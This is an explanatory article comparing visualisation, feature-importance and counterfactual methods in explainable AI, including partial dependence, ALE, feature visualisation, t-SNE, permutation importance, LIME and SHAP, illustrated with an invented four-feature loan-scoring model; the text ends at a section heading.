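# Visualisation, feature importance and counterfactual explanations: what each shows about an AI model and how they compare

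## Three ways to explain a model, and the loan example used to compare them

Explainable AI (XAI) is research that tries to show people why a machine-learning model gives its outputs. A model is a program that turns an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a credit score, using numbers that a computer has fitted to past examples. Each item of input, such as an applicant's income, a pixel or a word, is called a *feature*.

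Many explanations of AI models use one of three kinds of method. Visualisations show in pictures what a model does or has learned. Feature importance methods score how much each feature mattered. Counterfactual explanations give a change to the input that would have altered the output. People want explanations for different purposes. An engineer may be looking for a fault, and a regulator may want to understand the model as a whole. A doctor has to decide whether to follow the model's advice, and someone refused a loan wants to know what to do next.

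### Why an accurate model can be unreadable

Training adjusts a model's numbers until its errors on the examples are as small as possible. This procedure doesn't favour models that a person can follow, or restrict them to real causes. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, retells the case of a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that had lowered their risk, and this problem could not be seen from the model's accuracy on past records.

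Someone who could read the model might have caught it. By Lipton's strictest definition, a model is readable if a person can take the input and the model's numbers and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A short scoring formula meets this definition, but a neural network does not, because a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, as Christoph Molnar points out in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning. Anyone with access to the network can look up each number, but nobody can keep track of how they combine. The type of model matters less than its size. Lipton notes that a formula with a huge number of terms, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact network.

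Lenders put up with models they can't read because those models can predict well. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan records. Each method's score was the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. TabPFN-3, a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables, had the best average score, 0.764. It uses a lender's past cases to predict new ones without further training. CatBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, averaged 0.750.

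Logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and turns the sum into a probability, remains a reference model for the industry and its regulators. In a further test on six of the datasets, with the default rate set at 15%, logistic regression scored 0.716 and TabPFN-3 scored 0.783.

That gap in accuracy is not inevitable. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, observe that readable models can perform comparably to opaque ones when the data are well structured and the features meaningful. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, cite an earlier comparison as strong evidence against a fixed trade-off between accuracy and readability. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a newer model that makes each prediction by taking a weighted average of the outcomes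 of known cases, using weights that anyone can inspect. It averaged 82.88% accuracy over 55 datasets, within 0.2% of its opaque counterpart. The model is only partly readable, however, because a neural network still determines how similar the cases are.

When nobody can read a model directly, the alternative is a *post-hoc explanation*, which is produced after training. Many post-hoc methods change the input and summarise how the output changes, without looking inside the model. Others use the model's internal quantities. Both kinds of method can give a *local* explanation, which explains one output, or a *global* explanation, which describes the model's behaviour over many inputs. A lender's letter to one refused applicant calls for a local explanation, while an auditor who wants to know how the lender's model treats debt in general needs a global one.

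Billa and colleagues stress that a post-hoc (after-the-fact) explanation is an approximation and may not match how the model reached its output. A readable model is in principle its own explanation, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that this too needs checking. They cite attention, a component of language-processing networks that assigns weights to words. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on whether they reflect the model's reasoning.

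### Three questions

Tim Miller's survey of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, but adds that explanations can also answer other kinds of question. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) turned this idea into a practical tool by sorting XAI methods by the question a user might ask the system. They then showed the list to 20 designers and user-experience specialists working on AI products at IBM. Three of the questions, "What if", "Why" and "How to be that", correspond closely to the three families of explanation.

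**How does the output vary?** A *visualisation* is a plot of how a model's outputs vary with its inputs, or an image showing what a part of a network responds to. The plots suit the "What if" question. The design guide *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) suggests tools for this question, including the partial dependence plot, which shows the model's average output as one feature moves through its range.

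**Feature importance** is a score for how much a feature matters, either to one output or to the model overall. A common global version measures how much worse the model predicts when that feature's values are shuffled among the cases. The local version, *feature attribution*, divides one output into shares for its features. These shares are measured against a *reference input*, also called the baseline, which can be one input or a set of inputs. Without it, "income added two points" means little, because the reader doesn't know what income it is being compared with. One widely used rule for dividing the output is the *Shapley value*, a feature's average contribution over all orders in which features can be added. SHAP is the family of methods that estimates it.

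With an image, the features are pixels, and an attribution is usually shown by colouring each pixel according to its share. The resulting *saliency map* counts as feature importance, even though it looks like a visualisation, because it displays a set of importance scores. Liao and colleagues put saliency maps in the same row of their table as local feature importance, and the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) also lists them among the attribution methods.

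**What would have to change?** A *counterfactual explanation* is a changed version of the input, usually as close as possible to the original, that receives a different output. It offers *recourse* if the person can make the change to get a better decision. For example, a loan applicant who was refused might have been approved if they were ten years younger, but this offers no recourse because they cannot change their age.

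Plots and counterfactuals both involve inputs that never occurred, so some classifications group them together. A plot shows the reader how the output responds to a change they choose in the input, whereas a counterfactual search starts from the output the reader wants and finds a change to the input that would produce it.

People can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) distinguish the information an explanation conveys from the information it leaves unspecified. For instance, a counterfactual lists features to change but doesn't specify how important those features were to the decision. Similarly, a high importance score for debt doesn't specify how much debt the applicant would have to pay off.

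### Faithful, plausible, useful

People may praise an explanation for three different qualities, whichever question it answers. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects what the model does; some authors call this correctness or fidelity. *Plausibility* is how convincing it is to a reader. *Usefulness* is how much it helps someone do a particular task. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers often conflate faithfulness and plausibility, and they give an imaginary case that distinguishes all three qualities.

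Suppose a model answers questions about a text, and an explanation system highlights the words that supposedly mattered. The system highlights random nouns and other content words when the model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. A user finds the highlighted words more convincing than the highlighted punctuation, so they trust the model more when it is right and make better decisions. The highlights on correct answers are plausible and the system is useful, but it is unfaithful because the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

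The example is deliberately extreme, but it shows that better performance by users doesn't prove an explanation is faithful. Human approval doesn't prove it either. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) says that researchers often measure plausibility by how closely a model's highlighted words match the ones human annotators marked. That rewards an explanation for matching what a person would have relied on, which may not be what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in this situation.

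An explanation that is faithful to the model but implausible to a person can be valuable. A faithful explanation of the pneumonia model would have shown asthma lowering the risk of death. A doctor would have found that absurd and suspected a problem with the model.

Faithfulness is also the hardest of the three to establish. Nobody has an independent record of a large model's reasoning to compare an explanation with, so researchers rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that conclusions from these tests can vary across tasks and models, and says that how to validate faithfulness remains an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, arguing that any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out.

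Usefulness is easier to measure once the task is fixed. In *forward simulation*, people predict a model's output after seeing explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes the quality being tested as "downstream utility", as opposed to internal faithfulness. In another task, people decide when to follow a model's advice, and the failure to watch for is *over-reliance*, or following the advice when it is wrong. *State over Tokens* (2025) raises this danger for the step-by-step reasoning that language models write out, because reasoning that looks rational can increase trust without justifying it.

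### The loan model

If we know a model's workings completely, we can check explanations against them. Xuan and colleagues similarly used only readable models when they tested people's understanding of explanations. With an opaque model, they could not have told whether a confused participant had misread the explanation or the explanation had misrepresented the model.

The model here is an invented one that decides on loans. It uses four features:

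- I is the applicant's income, in units of €10,000.
- D is the applicant's debt, also in units of €10,000.
- Y is the number of years the applicant has spent in the present job.
- G is 1 if the applicant has a guarantor and 0 if not.

The model computes

Score = 2I − D + 3G, minus a further D if Y is below 2

and approves the loan if the score is 6 or more.

Most of this score is a weighted sum, similar to real credit scoring. Lipton noted in 2016 that the American scoring company FICO trained its credit models with logistic regression and gave interpretability as a reason. Because of the last term, each €10,000 of debt lowers the score by one point for an applicant with two or more years in the job and by two points for an applicant with less. Debt therefore has no single effect on the score, and neither does time in the job, which matters only at the two-year mark and only for applicants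 with debt.

The applicant whose case needs explaining earns €40,000, owes €20,000, has been in the job for one year and has no guarantor (I=4, D=2, Y=1, G=0). Income adds 8 points, debt subtracts 2, and the short time in the job subtracts another 2, which gives a score of 4. The model refuses the loan.

The reference applicant earns €50,000, owes €10,000, has been in the job for five years and has no guarantor (I=5, D=1, Y=5, G=0). Income adds 10 points and debt subtracts 1, with no further deduction, so the score is 9 and the model approves the loan. Attributions that need a reference input use this second applicant.

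A formula with four features is an easy test, and a method that works on it may still fail on a network with millions of weights. But the formula is simple enough to understand fully, so any difference between two methods' answers about this refusal must come from the methods and the questions they are used to answer.

For the refused applicant, visualisation shows how the score changes as debt or income changes. Feature importance shows how much each feature contributed to the applicant's score of 4, compared with the reference applicant's 9. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would raise the score to 6.

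| Family | Question | Scope | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visualisation | How does the output vary? | Global or local | A plot of outputs against inputs, or an image of what part of a network responds to |
| Feature importance | What mattered? | Global, or local as feature attribution | A score for each feature; for an image, a saliency map |
| Counterfactual explanation | What would have to change? | Local | A changed input that receives a different output |

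## Plotting and picturing what a model has learned

The loan model has four features and a score, so a complete graph of it would need five dimensions. A plot instead varies one or two features and either averages over the others or holds them fixed, and that choice determines what the plot can miss. A single pixel means very little, so for image networks researchers instead make pictures of what the parts of the network respond to.

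### The average curve

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, proposed the partial dependence plot. To draw one for debt:

1. Choose a debt, say €10,000.
2. Give every applicant in the data that debt and leave their other features alone.
3. Run the model on these altered applicants and average the scores.
4. Repeat for other debts and join the averages with a line.

As a formula, where f is the model and there are n applicants,

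PD(d) = [f(d, others₁) + f(d, others₂) + … + f(d, othersₙ)] / n

Here "others₁" stands for all of the first applicant's features except debt. The procedure only requires running the model, so it works on any type of model.

Suppose half of the lender's applicants have been in their job for less than two years. An extra €10,000 of debt lowers their scores by two points and everyone else's by one, so the average curve falls by 1.5 points, although no applicant's score falls by that amount. Debt and time in the job *interact*, which means the effect of one depends on the value of the other.

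Friedman recognised that the plot captures a feature's influence completely only if that influence adds to or multiplies the effect of the other features. Otherwise, the average is a useful summary only when the interactions are weak. Friedman suggested checking this by drawing the curve for a few randomly chosen cases and seeing how far those curves differ from the average.

Readers can also mistake what a plot shows about the model for a fact about the world. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns medical researchers that partial dependence shows association, not causation. A hospital would make this mistake if it treated the pneumonia model's plot for asthma as medical fact.

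### One curve for each case

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, turned Friedman's check into a plot of its own. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves use the same altered cases but leave out the averaging, so the plot has one line for each applicant. The partial dependence curve is the average of these lines. With only the refused applicant and the reference applicant in the data, the scores would be:

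| Debt, in units of €10,000 | Refused applicant | Reference applicant | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

On the average curve, a debt of €20,000 gets a score of 6, just enough for approval. The refused applicant owes €20,000 but scores 4. The difference is easy to see on the individual curves, because one line is twice as steep as the other.

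An average can also hide an effect completely. Goldstein and colleagues modelled data from a clinical trial in which 156 patients with depression received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The average curve was flat, suggesting no difference between the treatments, but the curves for individual patients crossed. Depending on the patient, the model predicted that switching treatment would change the depression score by anything from −3 to +3 points. It generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

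Crossing lines in a plot may only be noise that the model has picked up. To test this, Goldstein and colleagues made 19 plots from simulated data in which treatment had no interactions, and placed the real plot among them. Someone guessing would pick the real plot one time in 20. The real plot was easy to identify in the depression trial, but much harder to tell from the others in a second test, on the acidity of white wines.

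Differences in slope can be hard to see when the lines start at different heights, so it helps to shift them all to a common starting point. Even then, the plot doesn't show which other feature causes them. The user has to guess one and colour the lines by it, which becomes hard when several features interact.

*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) automates the search with a method called GADGET, which repeatedly splits the data at whichever feature value makes the curves within each part most alike. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had a different effect on working days than on other days, which the single average curve had hidden. In the loan model, splitting the data at two years in the job would give two plots, with slopes of −2 and −1, each accurate for everyone in its group.

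*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) also uses the spread of the curves to find such regions, but does so to build a readable model.

### When features move together

Partial dependence and individual curves can both rely on unrealistic combinations of inputs. If a lender's data contain both small and very large debts, the second step of the procedure gives a very large debt to somebody on a tiny income, though no such applicant may ever have existed. The loan formula still gives a sensible score, but a model fitted to data without similar applicants can output almost anything for this one. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) raises the same problem in engineering, where the altered inputs may be physically implausible.

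Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, showed that partial dependence curves can be badly wrong when features are strongly correlated. The data had 200 cases with two features, x₁ and x₂, that were always nearly equal, and the true output was x₁ + x₂². A decision tree fitted these data well, but its partial dependence curve for x₁ was far too high at the low end because the average included combinations of low x₁ and high x₂ that never occurred in the data.

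An obvious repair is to average only over real applicants whose debt is close to the value in question. That creates a new error. If people with larger debts also tend to earn more, the average score may rise with debt, although debt lowers the score of every single applicant. Apley's solution, published in its final form with Zhu in 2020, was to average *differences* in the output. The *accumulated local effects* (ALE) plot for debt takes four steps:

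1. Cut the range of debts into intervals that hold about the same number of applicants.
2. For each applicant in an interval, compute the score with the debt at the interval's upper edge, minus the score with the debt at its lower edge.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest, then shift the whole curve so that its mean is zero.

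In symbols, before the final shift,

ALE(d) = Σₖ averageₖ [f(upper edgeₖ, others) − f(lower edgeₖ, others)]

where k runs over the intervals up to the one that contains d, and each average covers only the applicants in interval k. Every applicant's debt moves only slightly, so the altered cases stay close to real ones. Each applicant's income is the same on both sides of the subtraction, so in a model like this one its contribution cancels out.

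In one simulation in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026), two features had a correlation of 0.9 and the model was a well-tuned set of boosted trees fitted to 1,250 cases. For the first feature, the mean squared error was 0.281 for the partial dependence curve and 0.016 for the accumulated local effects curve, with each curve measured against the true curve it was meant to estimate.

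The correction doesn't always matter. On census records of 30,162 people, Apley found that accumulated local effects plots and partial dependence plots were nearly identical. However, an accumulated local effects plot of two features took about 15 seconds to compute, compared with 35 minutes for partial dependence.

Accumulated local effects need more data than partial dependence, because each interval has to supply its own average. Heiß and colleagues fitted a model made of smooth curves to 1,250 cases and drew the plots from the same cases. The error was 0.0022 for accumulated local effects and 0.0051 for partial dependence. When they instead fitted the model to 1,000 of the cases and drew the plots from the other 250, the errors rose to 0.0148 and 0.0089. They conclude that drawing these plots from the training data is safe in practice. For a model that has fitted noise in its training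 data, they prefer cross-validation, which means fitting the model several times, plotting each fit on the cases left out of it, and averaging the curves. *Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models* (2025) describes a method that reduces noise in the estimated effects by running the model at more than the usual two points for each case.

Interactions can still make the accumulated curve misleading. If all the applicants with debts below €20,000 were new to their jobs and all those with larger debts were not, the curve would fall by two points per €10,000 up to €20,000 and by one point per €10,000 after that. Each applicant's own score would fall at a constant rate as debt rose, but a reader would conclude from the curve that the first €20,000 does more harm per euro than the rest. Apley calls the question of which single curve is better in such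 cases "largely academic", because nobody should read a single curve without looking at the interaction too.

Goldstein and colleagues put a dot on each individual curve at the case's actual value, so that users can see where the curves run through regions with no data. In their model of white wines, predicted quality for many low-alcohol wines fell as pH rose, then began to climb. The climbing part had no dots, so it was an extrapolation. This check also helps guard against deception, since a developer can make a plot look harmless by changing how the model behaves on inputs that never occur.

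### Two features at once

A decision surface shows the output over two features together, using colours or contour lines, and marks the boundary where the decision changes. For applicants with less than two years in the job and no guarantor, the loan score is 2I − 2D, so the model approves when 2I − 2D is at least 6. The boundary is the line

I = D + 3

The refused applicant, with an income of 4 and a debt of 2, is on the refusal side of the boundary because the model requires an income of 5 at that debt. For people with two or more years in the job, the boundary is I = D/2 + 3, so an income of 4 would be enough at the same debt.

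This surface holds the other two features fixed, whereas a two-feature partial dependence plot averages over them, which brings back the earlier problem. If half the applicants are new to their jobs and none has a guarantor, the averaged boundary is I = 0.75D + 3. At a debt of 2, this gives a required income of 4.5, which is too low for one half of the applicants and higher than the other half need. Anyone plotting a surface for a particular person should therefore state the values at which the other features are fixed.

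Surfaces are good for revealing an interaction between the two features they show. Friedman modelled the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from the concentrations of other elements. The surface for gallium and zirconium showed that neither had much effect when the other was at its lowest, and that each had more effect as the other increased. Separate curves for the two elements could not have shown this.

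Plots of feature pairs can still miss an interaction among three features, and choosing which pairs to plot is difficult because four features make six pairs and 30 make 435. *Partial dependence plots*, a page in the documentation for the widely used software library scikit-learn, explains that the limits of human perception keep plots to one or two features, which users tend to choose from among the most important. To choose them this way, users need some way of scoring importance.

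The accumulated version of the surface shows only the interaction and leaves out each feature's separate effect, so it can fall even when the prediction rises. In the census model, which predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, the surface fell by 0.5 as the weekly hours of 75-year-olds went from 35 to 80. Once Apley added back the separate effect of hours, the prediction rose by about 0.6. Apley also marked in black the combinations for which there were no data, a simple precaution that would improve most plots of this kind.

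### Pictures of what a network responds to

*Feature visualisation* creates an image that strongly activates one unit inside a network, such as a neuron. Here "feature" means a pattern the network has learned to detect, not an item of input. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) sets out the method for GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs.

The process starts from an image of random noise. At each step the computer works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, and changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases it. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), which applies the method to more recent types of network, writes the step as

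x ← x + η × ∂a/∂x

where x is the image, a is the unit's activation and η sets the size of the step. Olah and colleagues took 2,560 steps for each image.

Maximising a unit's activation a(x) alone produces mostly fine-grained noise, which excites the unit strongly but looks like nothing recognisable. To keep the image x natural, the computer instead maximises a(x) − λR(x), where R measures how unnatural the image is and λ sets how heavily R counts.

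One such condition penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, but this suppresses genuine edges along with the noise. Another shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. The most realistic pictures are made with the help of a second model that has learned what real images look like, but Olah and colleagues point out that nobody can then be sure which parts of the picture come from the network and which from the second model.

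A simpler alternative to optimising an image is to search a collection of photographs for the ones that activate the unit most. These images are natural, but it is hard to separate the effects of things that appear together in them. If a unit responds to photographs of birds on grass, the photographs alone don't show whether it detects the bird or the grass. An optimised image should contain only what activates the unit.

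In practice each method corrects the other. For one unit in GoogLeNet, the optimised image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then optimised several images at once, with an added term that favoured differences between them. Some of these images had no eyes, so the unit seemed more likely to be detecting fur. The photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur.

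Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. A single optimised image might have shown only one of these. Olah and colleagues took such cases as a sign that single neurons may be the wrong thing to visualise. Recent work often uses a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that re-expresses a layer's activity as many separate patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. *SALVE* (2025) starts from noise as usual but optimises the image for one of these patterns. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends the approach to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages.

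Newer image networks have also made the original problem worse. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) show in *VITAL* that established methods fill the picture with repeated fragments on these networks. Their method takes real images that activate the unit, records the distribution of activity they cause in earlier layers, and optimises a new image to cause a similar distribution rather than to maximise the unit's activation. Repeated fragments disappear because they would cause too much activity of one kind.

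This makes the pictures depend partly on photographs again, which optimisation was meant to avoid, so incidental details such as grass can return. Görgün and colleagues address this by giving more weight to the activity that contributes to the unit's response. Their pictures are clearer, but the method still fails on objects in complex spatial arrangements.

*DEXTER* (2025) goes further towards realism by leaving the drawing to the image generator Stable Diffusion and optimising only the text prompt. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that a prompt can't capture everything in an image, and that more information is lost for units deep inside a network than for its final outputs. It proposes EnergyDPS as an alternative. A very realistic picture should, if anything, make a user more careful, because the generator will draw a convincing dog whether or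 not the unit needs one to activate.

The best way to check a picture is to turn it into a prediction, such as "this unit will respond to fur without a face", and test that on new photographs. Even this check assumes that nobody has tampered with the network, because someone who controls it can alter it to produce misleading pictures. Experiments with human participants are needed to find out whether the pictures help people predict a unit's behaviour.

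### Maps of internal representations

A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Inputs that the network treats as similar usually have similar embeddings. To see these similarities, researchers reduce each embedding to two numbers, often with t-SNE or UMAP, and plot the input as a point.

t-SNE turns the distances between embeddings into probabilities that one point is a neighbour of another. It then moves the points around on the page until the neighbour probabilities there match the original ones as closely as possible. If a network has learned to separate cats from dogs, the map will usually show two islands, and a dog on the cat island is worth investigating.

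The islands may look much more distinct than they are. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that the same map can come from data with strong clusters or with hardly any, because adding a constant to all the squared distances leaves the neighbour probabilities unchanged. Suppose points in the same group are 1 unit apart and points in different groups are 3 units apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 100 to each gives distances of about 10.05 and 10.44, so the groups are now barely separated, but t-SNE draws the same map.

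Bergam and colleagues also prove that t-SNE can't show one point as extremely far from all the others. In their experiments, t-SNE often placed distant outliers inside an ordinary cluster, where a user looking for unusual inputs would miss them.

*Ptolemy* (2026), which uses UMAP to map thousands of data analyses, gives sensible advice on reading such maps. Nearby points are similar and distant points are unrelated, but twice the distance doesn't mean half the similarity, and the axes have no meaning. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that analysts commonly interpret the distances between clusters on maps that don't preserve them. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) proposes mapping each cluster separately and then arranging the clusters to preserve their relative distances.

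Even closeness on a map is less reliable than the guide suggests. Bergam and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Snoeck and others that any map with a fixed, small number of dimensions misrepresents neighbourhoods for almost all datasets. A user who finds something interesting on a map should check it by measuring distances in the embeddings.

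## Scoring which inputs mattered

### Shuffling one feature at a time

*Permutation importance* is the name of the shuffling measure mentioned earlier. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which combine many decision trees, but it works on any model. For debt, the steps are:

1. Measure the model's average error on applicants whose outcomes are known.
2. Shuffle the debts among those applicants at random and leave their other features alone.
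3. Run the model on the shuffled data and measure the average error again.
4. Subtract the first error from the second.

Importance(debt) = average error with debts shuffled − average error with real debts

Permutation importance takes one extra run through the data for each feature, or a few if the user averages several shuffles. It doesn't require retraining the model.

Suppose the loan score predicts some outcome perfectly, so the error starts at zero, and errors are squared. The data contain only the refused applicant and the reference applicant, so shuffling a feature means swapping their values. Swapping their incomes changes the scores from 4 and 9 to 6 and 7, an average squared error of 4. Swapping their debts gives 6 and 8, an average of 2.5, and so does swapping their times in the job. The guarantor's importance is 0 because neither applicant has one, so shuffling that feature makes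 no difference in these data, even though the formula awards three points for a guarantor.

A feature's importance score can be negative. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, a 2018 paper on measuring how much a model relies on its features, points out that a model may use a feature in a way that makes its predictions worse, so shuffling that feature's values improves them.

Correlated features cause more trouble. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features, so they knew the right ranking. Two of the features had a correlation of 0.9. In random forests and neural networks, these two ranked above three others with the same weight, and often above one with a larger weight. In a linear model, the order was correct. The errors arise because shuffling, like partial dependence plots, creates cases unlike any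 in the training data. For example, if a medical model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy produces records of pregnant men.

One fix is to shuffle a feature only in ways that keep its relationship with the other features. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, tried this on a regression model of house prices in Boston. With ordinary shuffling, the most important feature was the share of land zoned for large plots, scoring about 220. One form of restricted shuffling cut that score to 0.72 and ranked property tax and access to highways highest. Another cut it only to 54, so the scores also depend on which restriction is used. The scores for a random forest fitted to the same data changed much less.

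Restricted shuffling also changes what the score measures. According to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), it estimates how much accuracy would fall if someone dropped the feature and refitted the model, which can greatly understate the importance of a correlated feature. If a lender's data recorded income twice, each column would score about zero, even if the model relied heavily on both. In the ten-feature simulation, Borgonovo and colleagues calculate that the correct restricted importance is 0.033 for each of the two correlated features and 0.176 for uncorrelated features with the same weight.

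### Fitting a simple model around one case

Permutation importance is global, so it can't explain one applicant's refusal. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a local method called LIME, which approximates the model near one input with a formula short enough to read:

1. Make many altered copies of the input. For a text, delete words at random. For an image, grey out patches of similar pixels.
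2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Pick the few words or patches that best predict the outputs, and fit a weighted sum of them.

The fitted formula g minimises

Σ exp(−distance² / σ²) × [f(copy) − g(copy)]²

where f is the model and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A limit on the number of words or patches keeps g short. Each coefficient in g estimates how much the output changes, for inputs like this one, when that word or patch is present.

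The time needed to explain a prediction depends on the number of copies and the speed of the model. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of the image network Inception took about ten minutes.

With a table of numbers, the copies have slightly different values instead of missing words. Here σ can determine which features appear in the explanation. The refused applicant has been in the job for one year. If every copy with significant weight has less than two years, the loan score is exactly 2I − 2D + 3G, so LIME gives debt a coefficient of −2 and time in the job a coefficient of 0. If the neighbourhood is wider, with times in the job spread evenly from zero to four years, debts averaging €20,000, and all copies weighted equally, the best-fitting formula has coefficients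 of −1.5 for debt and +0.75 for each year in the job.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest telling the user how well g fits the copies. This would reveal the problem with the wide neighbourhood, where no weighted sum can follow the jump at two years. It would not reveal the problem with the narrow one, where g fits perfectly but the explanation omits a feature that, after one more year, would raise the score to 6, enough for approval. Running LIME at several widths would show the difference. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) likewise argues that users shouldn't overlook the uncertainty in how LIME fits its explanations.

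### Sharing out the score

Shapley values add up exactly to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score, whereas LIME's coefficients need not add up to any particular total. The rule for calculating them comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017) based SHAP on this rule in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

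The calculation starts from the reference applicant and switches features, one at a time, to the refused applicant's values. A set of switched features is called a *coalition*. Neither applicant has a guarantor, so that feature can be left out. With three features to switch, there are eight coalitions. The last column uses a second reference applicant, discussed below.

| Features switched to the refused applicant's values | Score, reference with five years in the job | Score, reference with one year in the job |
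| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9 | 8 |
| Income | 7 | 6 |
| Debt | 8 | 6 |
| Tenure (time in the job) | 8 | 8 |
| Income and debt | 6 | 4 |
| Income and tenure | 6 | 6 |
| Debt and tenure | 6 | 6 |
| All three | 4 | 4 |

Switching income always lowers the score by 2, so income's share is −2. Switching debt lowers it by 1 if tenure still has its reference value (9 to 8) and by 2 if tenure has already changed (8 to 6). Debt comes before tenure in half of the possible orders, so its share is the average, −1.5. The same reasoning gives tenure −1.5. The guarantor's share is 0, so the four shares add up to −5, the change from 9 to 4.

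For M features, the general formula is

Shareᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every coalition S without feature i, v(S) is the score in the table, and |S| is the number of features in S. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Debt and tenure together cost one point more than they do separately, and the Shapley rule splits that point equally between them.

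Lundberg and Lee show that among explanations that add up a share for each feature, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the shares add up to the model's output, missing features get a share of zero, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every coalition of features. The proof takes the coalitions' scores as given, but those scores depend on choices the user makes.

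Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical. Four features have 16 coalitions, but 30 have more than a billion. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method, runs the model on a sample of coalitions and fits a weighted sum to the outputs, much as LIME does. The weight for a coalition of s features is

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four features, coalitions of one or three features get a weight of 0.25 and pairs get 0.125. With these weights the fit recovers the Shapley values, which LIME's own weights generally don't. There are shortcuts for particular types of model. TreeSHAP is a fast version for decision trees, and in a weighted sum of independent features each share is just the feature's weight times its distance from the average.

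### The choice of reference

Suppose the lender compares the refused applicant with someone who also has one year in the job but otherwise matches the first reference applicant. This new reference applicant scores 8. The right-hand column of the table now gives income −2, debt −2, tenure 0 and guarantor 0, which add up to −4. Changing the reference has removed tenure from the explanation, although the model and the refused applicant are the same.

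Both explanations are correct, but the first compares the applicant with an established employee and the second with somebody equally new to the job. A reference of all zeros, which many programs use for neural networks, has a score of 0, so income's share becomes +8 and debt's becomes −4. Income, previously the largest reason for the low score, is now the only reason the score is above zero.

Using several references avoids depending on one person. Each input's share is then the average of its shares for each reference. With the two reference applicants weighted equally, the shares are −2 for income, −1.75 for debt and −0.75 for tenure. The user still has to choose the references, for example all applicants or only those the lender approved.

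*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that every attribution method makes such assumptions, and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

### Following the gradient

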